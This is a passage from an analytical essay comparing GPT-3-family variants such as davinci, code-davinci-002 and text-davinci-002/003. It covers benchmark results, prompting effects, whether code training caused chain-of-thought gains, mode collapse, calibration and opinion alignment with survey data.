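Two larger benchmarks give firmer comparisons. MMLU has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. BIG-Bench Hard has about 6,500 items from 23 difficult tasks in language and symbolic reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023) collected scores for several GPT-3.5 models from their own earlier work and from the appendix of *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung and colleagues at Google, 2022).

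| Model | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 64.5 | 73.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 64.6 | 70.7 |

The collection focuses on chain-of-thought prompting, in which solved examples lead the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. It leaves out davinci, so these scores cover only models in the GPT-3.5 series.

On MMLU, the difference between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 is far too small to matter, since the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, code-davinci-002 leads text-davinci-003 by 3 points, almost four times the standard error of the difference. Text-davinci-002 is clearly behind both models on both benchmarks.

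*Chain-of-Thought Hub* uses few-shot prompts because they work for both base and instruction-tuned models. It warns that zero-shot tests suit instruction-tuned models and may underestimate base models. The same models can therefore rank differently on zero-shot and few-shot tests, even when both rankings are correct.

### Why text-davinci-002 came first in HELM

The best-known evaluation of this period, Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), ranked text-davinci-002 first in accuracy among 30 models from 12 organisations. Each prompt normally included five solved examples, which were the same for every model. Across the 16 main tests, text-davinci-002 was more accurate than the other model in over 90 percent of head-to-head comparisons, and it came first on all nine question-answering tests. HELM doesn't include text-davinci-003,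 which OpenAI released the month HELM was published.

Liang and colleagues list "the benefits of instruction-tuning" as their first finding. Another of their leading models, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, was also instruction-tuned and did about as well as models up to ten times its size. But text-davinci-002's own base model, code-davinci-002, seems to have been missing from most of the comparisons. On MMLU, text-davinci-002 scored 57.0 percent in HELM and Anthropic's model came second with 49.8. Code-davinci-002 scored 64.5 in the table above, so it can't have been in that ranking. The HELM result is consistent with a large benefit from instruction tuning, but also with text-davinci-002 having had an unusually strong base.

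HELM does compare the two models on reasoning tests, where code-davinci-002 was ahead:

| HELM test | code-davinci-002 (%) | text-davinci-002 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with abstract symbols | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning puzzles in plain English | 67.3 or 72.7 | 65.1 |
| Dyck (close a series of brackets correctly) | 80.2 | 59.4 |

The paper gives two different scores for code-davinci-002 on the puzzles in plain English, one in its summary and one in its detailed results. It also contradicts itself on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, calling text-davinci-002 the most accurate model with 38.5 percent but giving davinci 39.7 percent in the same sentence.

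Code-davinci-002 scored 0 percent on the LSAT, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. A model that lacked the ability would have scored close to the 20 percent expected from guessing, so the zero probably means that its answers weren't in the form the scoring program expected.

Davinci scored 67.5 percent on RAFT, a collection of 11 practical classification tasks, and text-davinci-002 scored 66.7. Text-davinci-002 fell behind because of one task, deciding which studies belong in a systematic review, where it scored 40.8 percent and several other models scored 97.5. If the 11 tasks count equally, matching those models on that task would have raised its average to about 72 percent.

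Few-shot scores can also depend on which examples are in the prompt, which Liang and colleagues measured in HELM by running their tests with three sets of examples. For 24 of 28 models, the typical difference between the best and worst set was less than 3 points. Three of the four exceptions were GPT-3 base models (davinci, curie and ada). On one reading comprehension test, davinci's F1 score was 37.6 with one set and 63.6 with another. A single few-shot score for davinci is therefore less dependable than one for most other models of the time.

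### Why base models gain more from examples

Across the ten datasets in the table of Ye and colleagues' results, adding three examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 24 points for davinci and 17 for code-davinci-002, but only 7 for text-davinci-002 and 6 for text-davinci-003. These averages are rough because they mix F1 with accuracy, but the difference between base and instruction-tuned models is large.

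Most of this difference comes from training. Solved examples show a base model what should come next, as the "Answer:" cue did for davinci, but an instruction-tuned model has already been trained to follow requests.

News summaries provide a cleaner test, because people judged them and no program had to find the answer. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) paid raters to judge summaries of 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with three raters for each summary. The table shows the share of summaries they considered faithful to the article and their average coherence rating on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper uses its own labels for the instruction-tuned models, and the API names below are the likely equivalents.

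| Model | Faithful, no examples | Faithful, five examples | Coherence, no examples | Coherence, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curie | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.77 | 3.87 |
| text-curie-001 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| davinci | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2.65 | 3.95 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.15 | 4.13 |

Comparing the two curie models is more informative because they probably share a base model, while davinci and text-davinci-002 don't. Without examples in the prompt, 29 percent of curie's summaries were faithful, compared with 97 percent of text-curie-001's. With five examples, the difference disappeared. Curie could therefore already write faithful summaries, but usually didn't without examples. Even with examples, its summaries were less coherent than text-curie-001's, so examples didn't provide all the benefits of instruction tuning.

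In one case, davinci wrote a summary of an article about a handbag and then added "What is the main idea of the article?", as if continuing a school worksheet. It also called the bag the most expensive in the world, which the article didn't support.

Poor examples in the prompt can also make a model's summaries less faithful. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues repeated the test with BBC articles from the XSUM dataset, where raters found only 37 percent of the reference summaries faithful to the article. With five of these reference summaries in the prompt, text-davinci-002's share of faithful summaries fell from 97 to 77 percent, and davinci's fell from 80 to 69 percent. Both models' summaries also became more coherent, probably because the examples had the style of a finished summary even when their facts were wrong.

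The large benefit of instruction tuning for summaries may be specific to models of that period. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compares 19 newer small models and finds that most summarise news about equally well before and after instruction tuning, though the base versions were often more factually accurate. The pretraining data of newer base models may contain many more written instructions and answers, but the paper leaves the cause to future research.

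Instruction tuning can also change how a model uses the examples it gets. Researchers have studied this with flipped labels, where every example in the prompt calls a positive review "negative" and a negative one "positive". A model that follows the examples will flip its own answers too, instead of relying on the usual meaning of the words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports experiments with several model families, including GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex. Instruction tuning made models better at learning new labels from examples but strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings even more.

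*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes the same loss and a way to reverse it. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols, so the models could learn the task only from the examples. The models then followed flipped labels much better, even though the fine-tuning had included none. Better answer parsing can't remove this kind of loss, because the model's behaviour has changed. The loss matters most when the examples in a prompt define an unusual task, and much less when they only show the layout of an ordinary one.

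### The way of asking can reverse a ranking

The choice between comparing probabilities and reading a written answer also affects variants differently. Liang and colleagues tested six models on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, in three ways: putting all the options in one prompt and asking for a letter, scoring each option separately by its probability, and doing the same with Brown and colleagues' correction for how likely the option is on its own. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost, but they included OPT-175B, a base model like davinci, and Anthropic's instruction-tuned model.

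| Method | OPT-175B (%) | Anthropic's model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Options scored separately, corrected | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Options scored separately | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| All options in one prompt | 30.9 | 69.6 |

OPT leads by 3 points with the corrected probabilities and trails by 39 in the exam format. Instruction tuning may not explain the whole reversal, because the two models differ in other ways too. But the exam format requires a model to choose an option and reply with its letter, which is closer to following a request than to continuing a text. Davinci would probably be at a similar disadvantage against text-davinci-002.

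Instruction-tuned models can have the opposite problem of writing too much, as did later models. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) had to add the instruction "Answer with only a single letter" because Anthropic's Claude 3 replied in full sentences, even though the example answers in the prompt were single letters.

### Did RLHF lower ability or change the form of answers?

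Ye and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes a model's responses more human-like but "compromises" its ability to solve some tasks. The best evidence is that text-davinci-003, the PPO model, sometimes scored lower than text-davinci-002. But longer answers could explain the lower scores instead, as with the alignment tax in the InstructGPT paper.

SQuAD 1.1 allows a test of the two explanations, because Ye and colleagues scored it in two ways. Exact match gives credit only if the answer has the same words as the reference. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference answer is "Jane Austen" and a model writes "It was written by Jane Austen". The answer contains both reference words, so recall is 1, but only two of its six words are in the reference, so precision is 1/3. F1 is then

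$$\frac{2 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 1}{\frac{1}{3} + 1} = 0.5$$

and exact match is 0, though the answer is right. If a model is merely wordy, it should therefore lose more on exact match than on F1, and it should recover when examples show it how short the answers should be.

| Model | F1, no examples | F1, three examples | Exact match, no examples | Exact match, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
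| code-davinci-002 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 77.3 | Unreliable |
| text-davinci-002 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 76.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 67.2 | 89.6 | 43.4 | 77.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 54.9 | 80.0 | 26.7 | 61.4 |

(The paper's exact-match scores for code-davinci-002 with three examples are copies of its F1 scores, so they can't be right.)

Both predictions hold. Without examples, text-davinci-003 is 11 points behind text-davinci-002 on F1 and 22 points behind on exact match. With three examples, it is ahead on both. As with the SFT model's scores on DROP, the recovery suggests that the model had not lost the ability. Ye and colleagues say that gpt-3.5-turbo's low zero-shot scores may come from its tendency to write full sentences that contain the right answer. Even with examples, its exact-match score is 19 points below its F1 score, so it may still have been adding words.

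Results on other tests are also evidence against a general drop in performance from RLHF. When the answer was a single label and the prompt had no examples, text-davinci-003 beat text-davinci-002 by 12 points on MNLI and 18 on QQP. With solved examples in the prompt, it also scored 4.6 points higher on MMLU and 3.5 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard.

With three examples, text-davinci-003 still scored 4 points below text-davinci-002 on both CoNLL and MRPC. The MRPC gap is hard to interpret because text-davinci-003's score varied by about 10 points between prompts. On CoNLL, text-davinci-003 could have been worse at finding names or had trouble with the required layout, and the scores don't show which.

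The larger unexplained loss is earlier in the family, between code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-002 scored 4.5 points lower on MMLU and 6.5 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard, even though the prompts for both models included solved examples that showed the answer format. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, a supervised fine-tuning method, and did not use PPO, a reinforcement learning method. If instruction tuning did reduce ability in the GPT-3.5 series, supervised fine-tuning is therefore a more likely cause than reinforcement learning.

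## Did code training cause the gains in step-by-step reasoning?

It is unclear whether language models learned to reason step by step from source code. The popular idea that they did comes largely from the GPT-3 family, in which the models with a code-trained base did far better on multi-step problems than davinci did. But OpenAI changed several other things along with the code, and experiments designed to isolate the effect of code have had mixed results.

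### What writing out the steps added

The best-known test is GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google put eight solved problems in each prompt. The standard prompt gave only the question and answer for each example, while the chain-of-thought prompt also included the steps leading to the answer. One problem concerns a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. With the standard prompt, the model answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and answered 9.

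The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved. PaLM is a family of Google models.

| Model | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Including reasoning steps in the worked examples tripled the scores of text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, and code-davinci-002 beat the largest PaLM model. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) replicated the code-davinci-002 result, reporting 61.2 percent with the same eight worked examples.

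Code-davinci-002 also did much better than text-davinci-002, its instruction-tuned descendant. Arithmetic errors don't explain the gap, which barely changed when Wei and colleagues used a calculator to redo the sums in each answer. With the sums redone, code-davinci-002 scored 65.4 and text-davinci-002 scored 49.6.

The content of the steps seems to matter, not just the extra text. Wei and colleagues tested this on LaMDA, another Google model, which solved 6.5 percent of the problems with the standard prompt and 14.3 percent with steps. It solved 6.4 percent when it wrote a row of dots before the answer and 6.1 percent when it wrote the steps after the answer. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, steps instead lowered code-davinci-002's score from 82.3 to 77.9.

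Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only in models with around 100 billion parameters. For GPT-3, they tested text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-002, but not davinci, and treated the four as different sizes of one model. But text-davinci-002 has a different base model from the other three, so the jump in its score reflects the new base as well as its size.

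### How davinci did with the same prompts

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) did test davinci in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, but on MultiArith, a set of 600 maths problems that are easier than GSM8K's but still take several steps. They got the model to write out its steps without any solved examples by starting its answer with "Let's think step by step". They then sent the whole text back to the model with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" at the end, and took the first number that followed.

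The table shows the percentage of MultiArith problems solved. The last row comes from Wei and colleagues, whose eight examples Kojima and colleagues reused.

| Model | No examples, answer only | No examples, "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples, answer only | Eight examples, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
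| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | Not tested | Not tested | 44.0 | 96.2 |

It's reasonable to compare the last row with the others because both teams tested text-davinci-002 with eight examples and got almost the same scores. Wei and colleagues got 33.8 without reasoning steps and 91.7 with them.

Chain-of-thought prompting with eight worked examples raised davinci's score by 36 points, to more than five times its original level. The phrase "Let's think step by step" raised davinci's score by only 16 points, compared with 61 for text-davinci-002. Part of that difference may come from the choice of phrase. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases, but only on text-davinci-002, whose scores ranged from 9.3 to 78.7 percent, so another phrase might have worked better for davinci.

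Instruction tuning explains some of the pattern. Text-davinci-001, which has the same base as davinci, did much better than davinci with "Let's think step by step" (47.8 against 19.0), but davinci did better with eight worked examples (44.3 against 36.8). So instruction tuning helped the older base produce step-by-step reasoning on request, but it didn't improve that reasoning when the prompt included examples.

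The largest differences appear when the base model changes. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 both had FeedME training, but text-davinci-002 scored 56 points higher with worked examples. The difference between the two base models, davinci and code-davinci-002, was 52 points.

Much of that improvement appeared even without written-out steps. When both base models gave only an answer, code-davinci-002 was already 36 points ahead and scored about as well as davinci did with steps. Steps also helped code-davinci-002 more, removing 93 percent of its errors compared with 39 percent of davinci's. Any explanation of its performance therefore has to account for both better direct answers and a larger benefit from steps.

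The only difference Kojima and colleagues knew of between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 was that OpenAI had fine-tuned them on data from different periods. They also cited the InstructGPT paper as evidence that OpenAI hadn't specially designed text-davinci-002 for multi-step reasoning, but that paper doesn't describe the model's base or how OpenAI tuned it. They did list the lack of public information about training data as a limitation.

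### The argument that code was the cause

In their December 2022 essay, which the Interconnects newsletter article *Code* quotes at length, Fu and colleagues argued that the GPT-3.5 models probably learned to reason step by step from training on code. They argued mainly by elimination. The original GPT-3 couldn't do chain-of-thought reasoning, they wrote, and text-davinci-001 did it badly despite its instruction tuning, which left training on code as "the number one suspect".

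They also suggested that code might help because procedural programming means writing a task as a sequence of steps, and object-oriented programming means splitting a complex task into simpler parts. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites other researchers who point out that code is logically consistent and less ambiguous than ordinary language. Interconnects adds that a program works only if it uses the functions defined earlier in the file exactly right, while a story can still work with some inconsistency.

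The essay's main comparisons all have other possible explanations:

| Evidence in the essay | Problem |
|---|---|
| davinci had no code training and couldn't do chain-of-thought reasoning | Its MultiArith score rose from 8.1 to 44.3 with worked examples |
| text-davinci-001 did much worse than the later models | The later models have a new base, which differs in more than code |
| PaLM's training data was 5 percent code, and it could do chain-of-thought reasoning | On GSM8K, steps helped only the larger PaLM models, so code was not enough on its own |
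| code-davinci-002 and its descendants could do it | They all share one base, so they amount to a single case |
| Code models with 12 billion parameters also reasoned well | No model of the same size and data, but without code, was available for comparison |

The first row matters most because davinci benefited from writing out steps even though its only code came from ordinary web pages. A model therefore didn't need a large amount of code to get this benefit.

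Training on a moderate amount of code wasn't enough to produce the gains either. GPT-J's training data was about 8 percent code, but its MultiArith score fell from 2.7 to 2.5 when Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. With 6 billion parameters, the model was probably too small to benefit. Code could still have improved reasoning in a large model, but that is a weaker claim than the one in the essay's first comparison.

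The comparison with text-davinci-001 also depends on the version of Wei and colleagues' paper. Fu and colleagues took the model's poor result from the first version, which appeared in January 2022, two months before OpenAI released text-davinci-002. The later version uses text-davinci-002 instead, so the chain-of-thought score for "GPT-3" comes from a different model in each version.

Fu and colleagues stated their conclusion more cautiously than many people who repeated it. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a reader's summary, records that they called code the "likely" source of complex reasoning and put "why?" next to that ability in their table of models. They also thought that code-davinci-002 was very probably not built on the original davinci. This weakens their argument, because ruling out instruction tuning leaves code as the only explanation if nothing else about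 the base model changed, but not otherwise. According to Interconnects, they described the matter as an open research problem.

They kept editing the essay until May 2023 and thanked several readers for suggestions that made it more complete. One of those readers was Aman Madaan, first author of the study of common-sense tasks written as Python.

Yao Fu, the essay's first author, later gave a broader explanation in his doctoral thesis, *Improving Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), writing that every stage of a model's development contributes to its reasoning. He also writes that reasoning typically emerges with scale, so a model is likely to reason better the more computation goes into it, if the data are clean and training is stable. The thesis lists the 2022 essay among the work that influenced it, but does not study pretraining because university researchers lack the computing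 power to do so.

*When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?* (2023) reports that Codex does better than GPT-3 at arithmetic reasoning "even if" Codex and GPT-3.5 have the same number of parameters, and suggests that training on code may foster reasoning. But OpenAI never published the size of code-davinci-002, and GPT-3.5 was also trained on code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code training.

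### What else changed with the new base

OpenAI's documentation shows that davinci and code-davinci-002 differ in at least three ways. Code-davinci-002 had a large amount of source code in its training data, its training text ended 20 months later, and its context window was almost four times as long. OpenAI didn't disclose how large the model was, how much text it was trained on, how much of that text was mathematical, or how the training was set up, so any of these could have changed too.

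More training is another plausible explanation for the gains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold, which is the same for all of those tasks. Training on more text or using a larger network lowers the loss. Code-davinci-002 could therefore have crossed a threshold that davinci hadn't reached, even if its extra training text had contained no code.

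Mathematical text could have had a more direct effect. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) trained four versions of a model on one trillion tokens each, three of them with added reasoning-style data. All three did better than the version without it. The best, which had the largest and most varied reasoning data, gained 28.4 percent in mathematics and 9 percent in code. If OpenAI collected more worked solutions and textbooks between 2019 and 2021, code-davinci-002 could have learned from them to write out steps.

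The longer context is less likely to have helped directly, since the eight worked examples also fit into davinci's prompt. It could have helped during training by letting the model learn from longer stretches of text. *Analysis of Emergence of Reasoning in Language Models* lists the long-range coherence of the pretraining data, along with its scale and diversity, among the properties that affect reasoning.

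Newer training data can also contain the test questions. This is unlikely to explain the gains on GSM8K, which came out in October 2021, four months after code-davinci-002's training text ends. MultiArith dates from 2015, so both base models could have seen it during training.

Comparing two models shows only the combined effect of everything that changed between them. To estimate the effects of five changes separately, a researcher would need at least six models with different combinations of those changes, even if the effects simply added up. OpenAI offered outsiders very few base models.

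The closest match to davinci was probably code-davinci-001, if OpenAI made it by training davinci further on code. Comparing the two models' chain-of-thought scores would have been the nearest thing to a test of code training alone. One earlier result suggests that something besides code training also mattered. When Madaan and colleagues tested code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002 on linking the steps of a plan, the newer model scored almost twice as high, although both had been trained on code.

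### Experiments that vary the amount of code

Outside researchers can train their own models on data they choose. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), Ma and colleagues compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with two models trained only on text, one the same size and one with 13 billion parameters. Given no solved examples in the prompt, the code-trained model did better than both on most of the reasoning tasks, which included logic, law, science and analogies.

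This supports the hypothesis, but code wasn't the only difference between the models. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the code-trained model was trained on about 42 billion tokens, almost 60 percent more than the roughly 26.5 billion used for each of the other two. The models also differed in some details of design and training. Training the larger model took about three times as much computation, so extra computation can't explain why the code-trained model beat it, but the extra data could. Ma and colleagues also found that including code early in training helped on some tasks.

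Petty and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid this problem. They trained models with 374 million parameters on web text and on code from GitHub, and varied the share of code in two ways. In the "competitive" setting, every model learned from 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less text. The share of code ranged from 0 to 90 percent. In the "additive" setting, every model learned from 132 billion tokens of text, and the researchers added code on top. If $m$ is the share of code, the total is then

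$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m}$$

In the additive setting, the highest share of code is 50 percent, which brings the total to 132/0.5 = 264 billion tokens. This setting has the opposite problem, since models with more code also get more training. For comparison, the researchers trained models on the same total amount of text alone. They repeated each condition with five different random starting points.

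The effect of code depended on the task:

| Task | Example | Effect of more code |
|---|---|---|
| Turning sentences into logical formulas | "A hedgehog ate the cake" | Better |
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | 68824 times 42716 | Better, up to a point |
| Rewriting sentences in the passive voice | "our vultures admired her walrus" | Worse |
| Understanding indirect answers | "Sharks never attack anybody" as a reply to "aren't you afraid?" | Worse |
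| General knowledge | How many legs do horses have? | Worse |
| Reasoning about fantasy stories | Who owns a soul that got lost in the post? | Worse |

Code had moderate effects on logical formulas. For the simpler version of the task, which puts sentence structures in new positions, the fitted line for the competitive setting rises by 14.7 percentage points as the share of code goes from 0 to 100 percent. The same line implies a gain of less than 4 points at 25 percent code. The researchers found that code made little difference to how well the models balanced their brackets, which suggests that the models had become better at working out who did what to whom.

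In arithmetic, the benefit grew with the number of digits. When code replaced text, scores peaked at 40 to 50 percent code and then tended to fall. The arithmetic result is the closest to the maths problems on which code-davinci-002 did so well, but multiplying two numbers doesn't require a model to work out from a story which calculations to do.

The models also got worse at rewriting sentences as their share of code rose in the additive setting, where they were all trained on the same amount of ordinary text, so a shortage of that text doesn't fully explain the losses. One of the tasks they got worse at was a form of reasoning, so code doesn't improve "reasoning" as a single general ability.

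Petty and colleagues also looked at all the non-programming tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks. They write that training on code tends to improve performance overall, but for multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, the change in the average was not significant. Code did significantly increase the spread of effects across those tasks and raise their upper quartile.

Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, also kept the total amount of data constant, with models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. According to Petty and colleagues' summary, more code again made the models worse at tasks that require world knowledge. Performance on natural-language tasks fell when code made up more than 25 percent of the data.

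*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with a fixed number of training tokens, training on pure code did not directly improve reasoning and worsened performance on knowledge-intensive tasks, especially mathematical reasoning. The study suggests that some of the gains in earlier work came from documents that mix code, ordinary language and mathematics.

That could explain why Petty and colleagues found a benefit in arithmetic. They left comments in the code they trained on, and they suspected that pairing a program with a description of what it does might be important. The same explanation could also apply to code-davinci-002, since OpenAI trained it on both text and code, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many documents combined the two.

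The 2026 study also repeats a mistake about GPT-3's history by crediting the InstructGPT paper with showing that a modest share of code substantially improves general performance. In that paper, Ouyang and colleagues studied training on human feedback and didn't vary the amount of code.

### Can small models settle the question?

If davinci has 175 billion parameters, it is more than 450 times as large as the models that Petty and colleagues trained. This difference in size matters more for chain-of-thought reasoning than for most other abilities. Wei and colleagues found that writing out steps lowered the scores of most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They saw small models write fluent but illogical steps or never reach an answer.

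Petty and colleagues had their models answer directly, and they warn that the models are too small to show how code affects instruction following or advanced learning from examples. Their results are good evidence that code can change what a model learns, even on tests unrelated to programming, but much weaker evidence about how much a very large model gains from writing out steps. Ma and colleagues concluded that code improved chain-of-thought reasoning at 2.6 billion parameters, but the unequal amounts of training data make it hard to attribute the improvement to code.

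The losses may not carry over to large models either. A small model has little capacity, so learning Python may leave less room for facts about the world. A model with hundreds of times as many parameters might learn both.

Fu's thesis suggests a way to study the question with small models, whose GSM8K scores he and his colleagues substantially improved by fine-tuning them on worked solutions. Researchers could pretrain two small models, one with code and one without, on the same number of tokens and the same amount of mathematical text. They could then fine-tune both on the same solutions and compare how well they solve new problems with and without writing out steps. A larger gain from steps in the code-trained model would directly support the hypothesis, while equal gains would suggest that code-davinci-002's advantage came from something else.

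## Which findings about confidence, opinions and human-like thinking hold for only some variants?

An accuracy test usually depends only on which answer a model ranks first. Tests of confidence and opinion also depend on how the model spreads probability across the other answers, and instruction tuning tends to concentrate that probability on fewer answers. Two variants can therefore be equally accurate but produce very different survey results.

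Suppose a base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and tuning has the effect of raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling the results:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{4}}{\sum_j p_j^{4}}$$

| | Answer A (%) | Answer B (%) | Answer C (%) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.30 |
| After tuning | 94 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

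Entropy measures the spread. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1.58 bits when three answers are equally likely.

Answer A leads in both rows, so accuracy doesn't change. But if 60 percent of the public choose A in a survey, only the untuned model answers like the public. Real tuning also changes which answers lead, so its effects are rarely this simple, but both FeedME and PPO can narrow the spread of answers.

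Results on psychological tests can depend on the variant for a different reason. Many of these tests are designed to catch a person's first, unguarded answer, and instruction tuning changes how a model usually answers.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent should be correct. To measure this, a tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

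$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose the model in the example answers 100 similar questions and gets 60 right. Before tuning, its confidence is 0.60, so its calibration error is 0. After tuning, it gives the same answers with a confidence of 0.94, so its calibration error is 0.34.

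HELM also measured calibration and found that its relation to accuracy varied by dataset. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA. Since the models also differed in base, size and developer, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Still, one can't assume that the most accurate GPT-3 variant is also the best calibrated, or that a calibration score for davinci applies to text-davinci-002.

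Real tuning probably does more than sharpen the probabilities that were already there. If it only sharpened them, a user could reverse it by raising the sampling temperature. Sampling at a temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$, so a temperature of 4 would restore the 60, 30 and 10 percent in the example. But the writer Gwern Branwen's page *mode collapse* describes temperature as useless after such training, and lists an inability to generate random numbers among the side effects.

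### The mode collapse episode

"Mode collapse" is a name for this loss of variety. It became attached to the GPT-3 family through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher known as janus, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post described how text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same answers where davinci's varied. When asked for a random number, for example, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Users also noticed that in open-ended writing it could assign about 99 percent probability to one exact wording, although many others would have worked as well.

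The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". After learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF for the model, janus withdrew that explanation in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, cut "due to RLHF" from the title and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post gave RLHF as the cause. janus left the observations unchanged because they didn't depend on the explanation.

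The episode is evidence that text-davinci-002 gave less varied answers than davinci, but not that RLHF made GPT-3 repetitive. Even the claim that instruction tuning made it repetitive is slightly too strong, because davinci is not the base model of text-davinci-002. Comparing text-davinci-002 with code-davinci-002 would have given better evidence.

A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defines mode collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence and a fall in its entropy. It reports more collapse in text-davinci-002, which had only supervised fine-tuning, than in RLHF models, and some cases in which RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. But to one commenter who had read samples, text-davinci-003 seemed much more collapsed than text-davinci-002, which seemed much more collapsed than davinci. The commenter wondered whether the two tuned variants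 collapsed on different prompts. If so, which variant looked worse would depend on the prompts chosen.

### Comparing models with the American public

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion. Six of the models were from the GPT-3 family and three were from AI21 Labs. The surveys also supplied the answers of thousands of people in 60 demographic groups.

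They recorded the probability of each option's letter and compared the resulting distribution with the human one:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD\big(D_m(q),\,D_h(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

$Q$ is the set of questions, $N$ is the number of options, and $D_m$ and $D_h$ are the model's and the people's distributions. $WD$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times steps moved that turns one distribution into the other. Moving probability from "a great deal" to "not at all" therefore adds more to the distance than moving it to "a fair amount". A score of 1 is a perfect match.

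The table shows the scores for some of the groups.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
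| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

Davinci's scores for liberals and conservatives are almost the same in this study, although people often summarise it as showing that GPT-3 is liberal. Text-davinci-003 is 0.05 closer to very liberal people than to very conservative ones. But it is further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals, though the increase in distance is smaller for liberals.

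Two comparisons in the table come close to isolating the effect of a training method. Scores fell by 0.06 to 0.09 from davinci to text-davinci-001, where the documented step is FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning. They fell by 0.05 to 0.07 from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, where the documented step is PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Supervised fine-tuning therefore moved the models away from the public at least as much as reinforcement learning did. Scores rose from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, but the base model also changed in that step.

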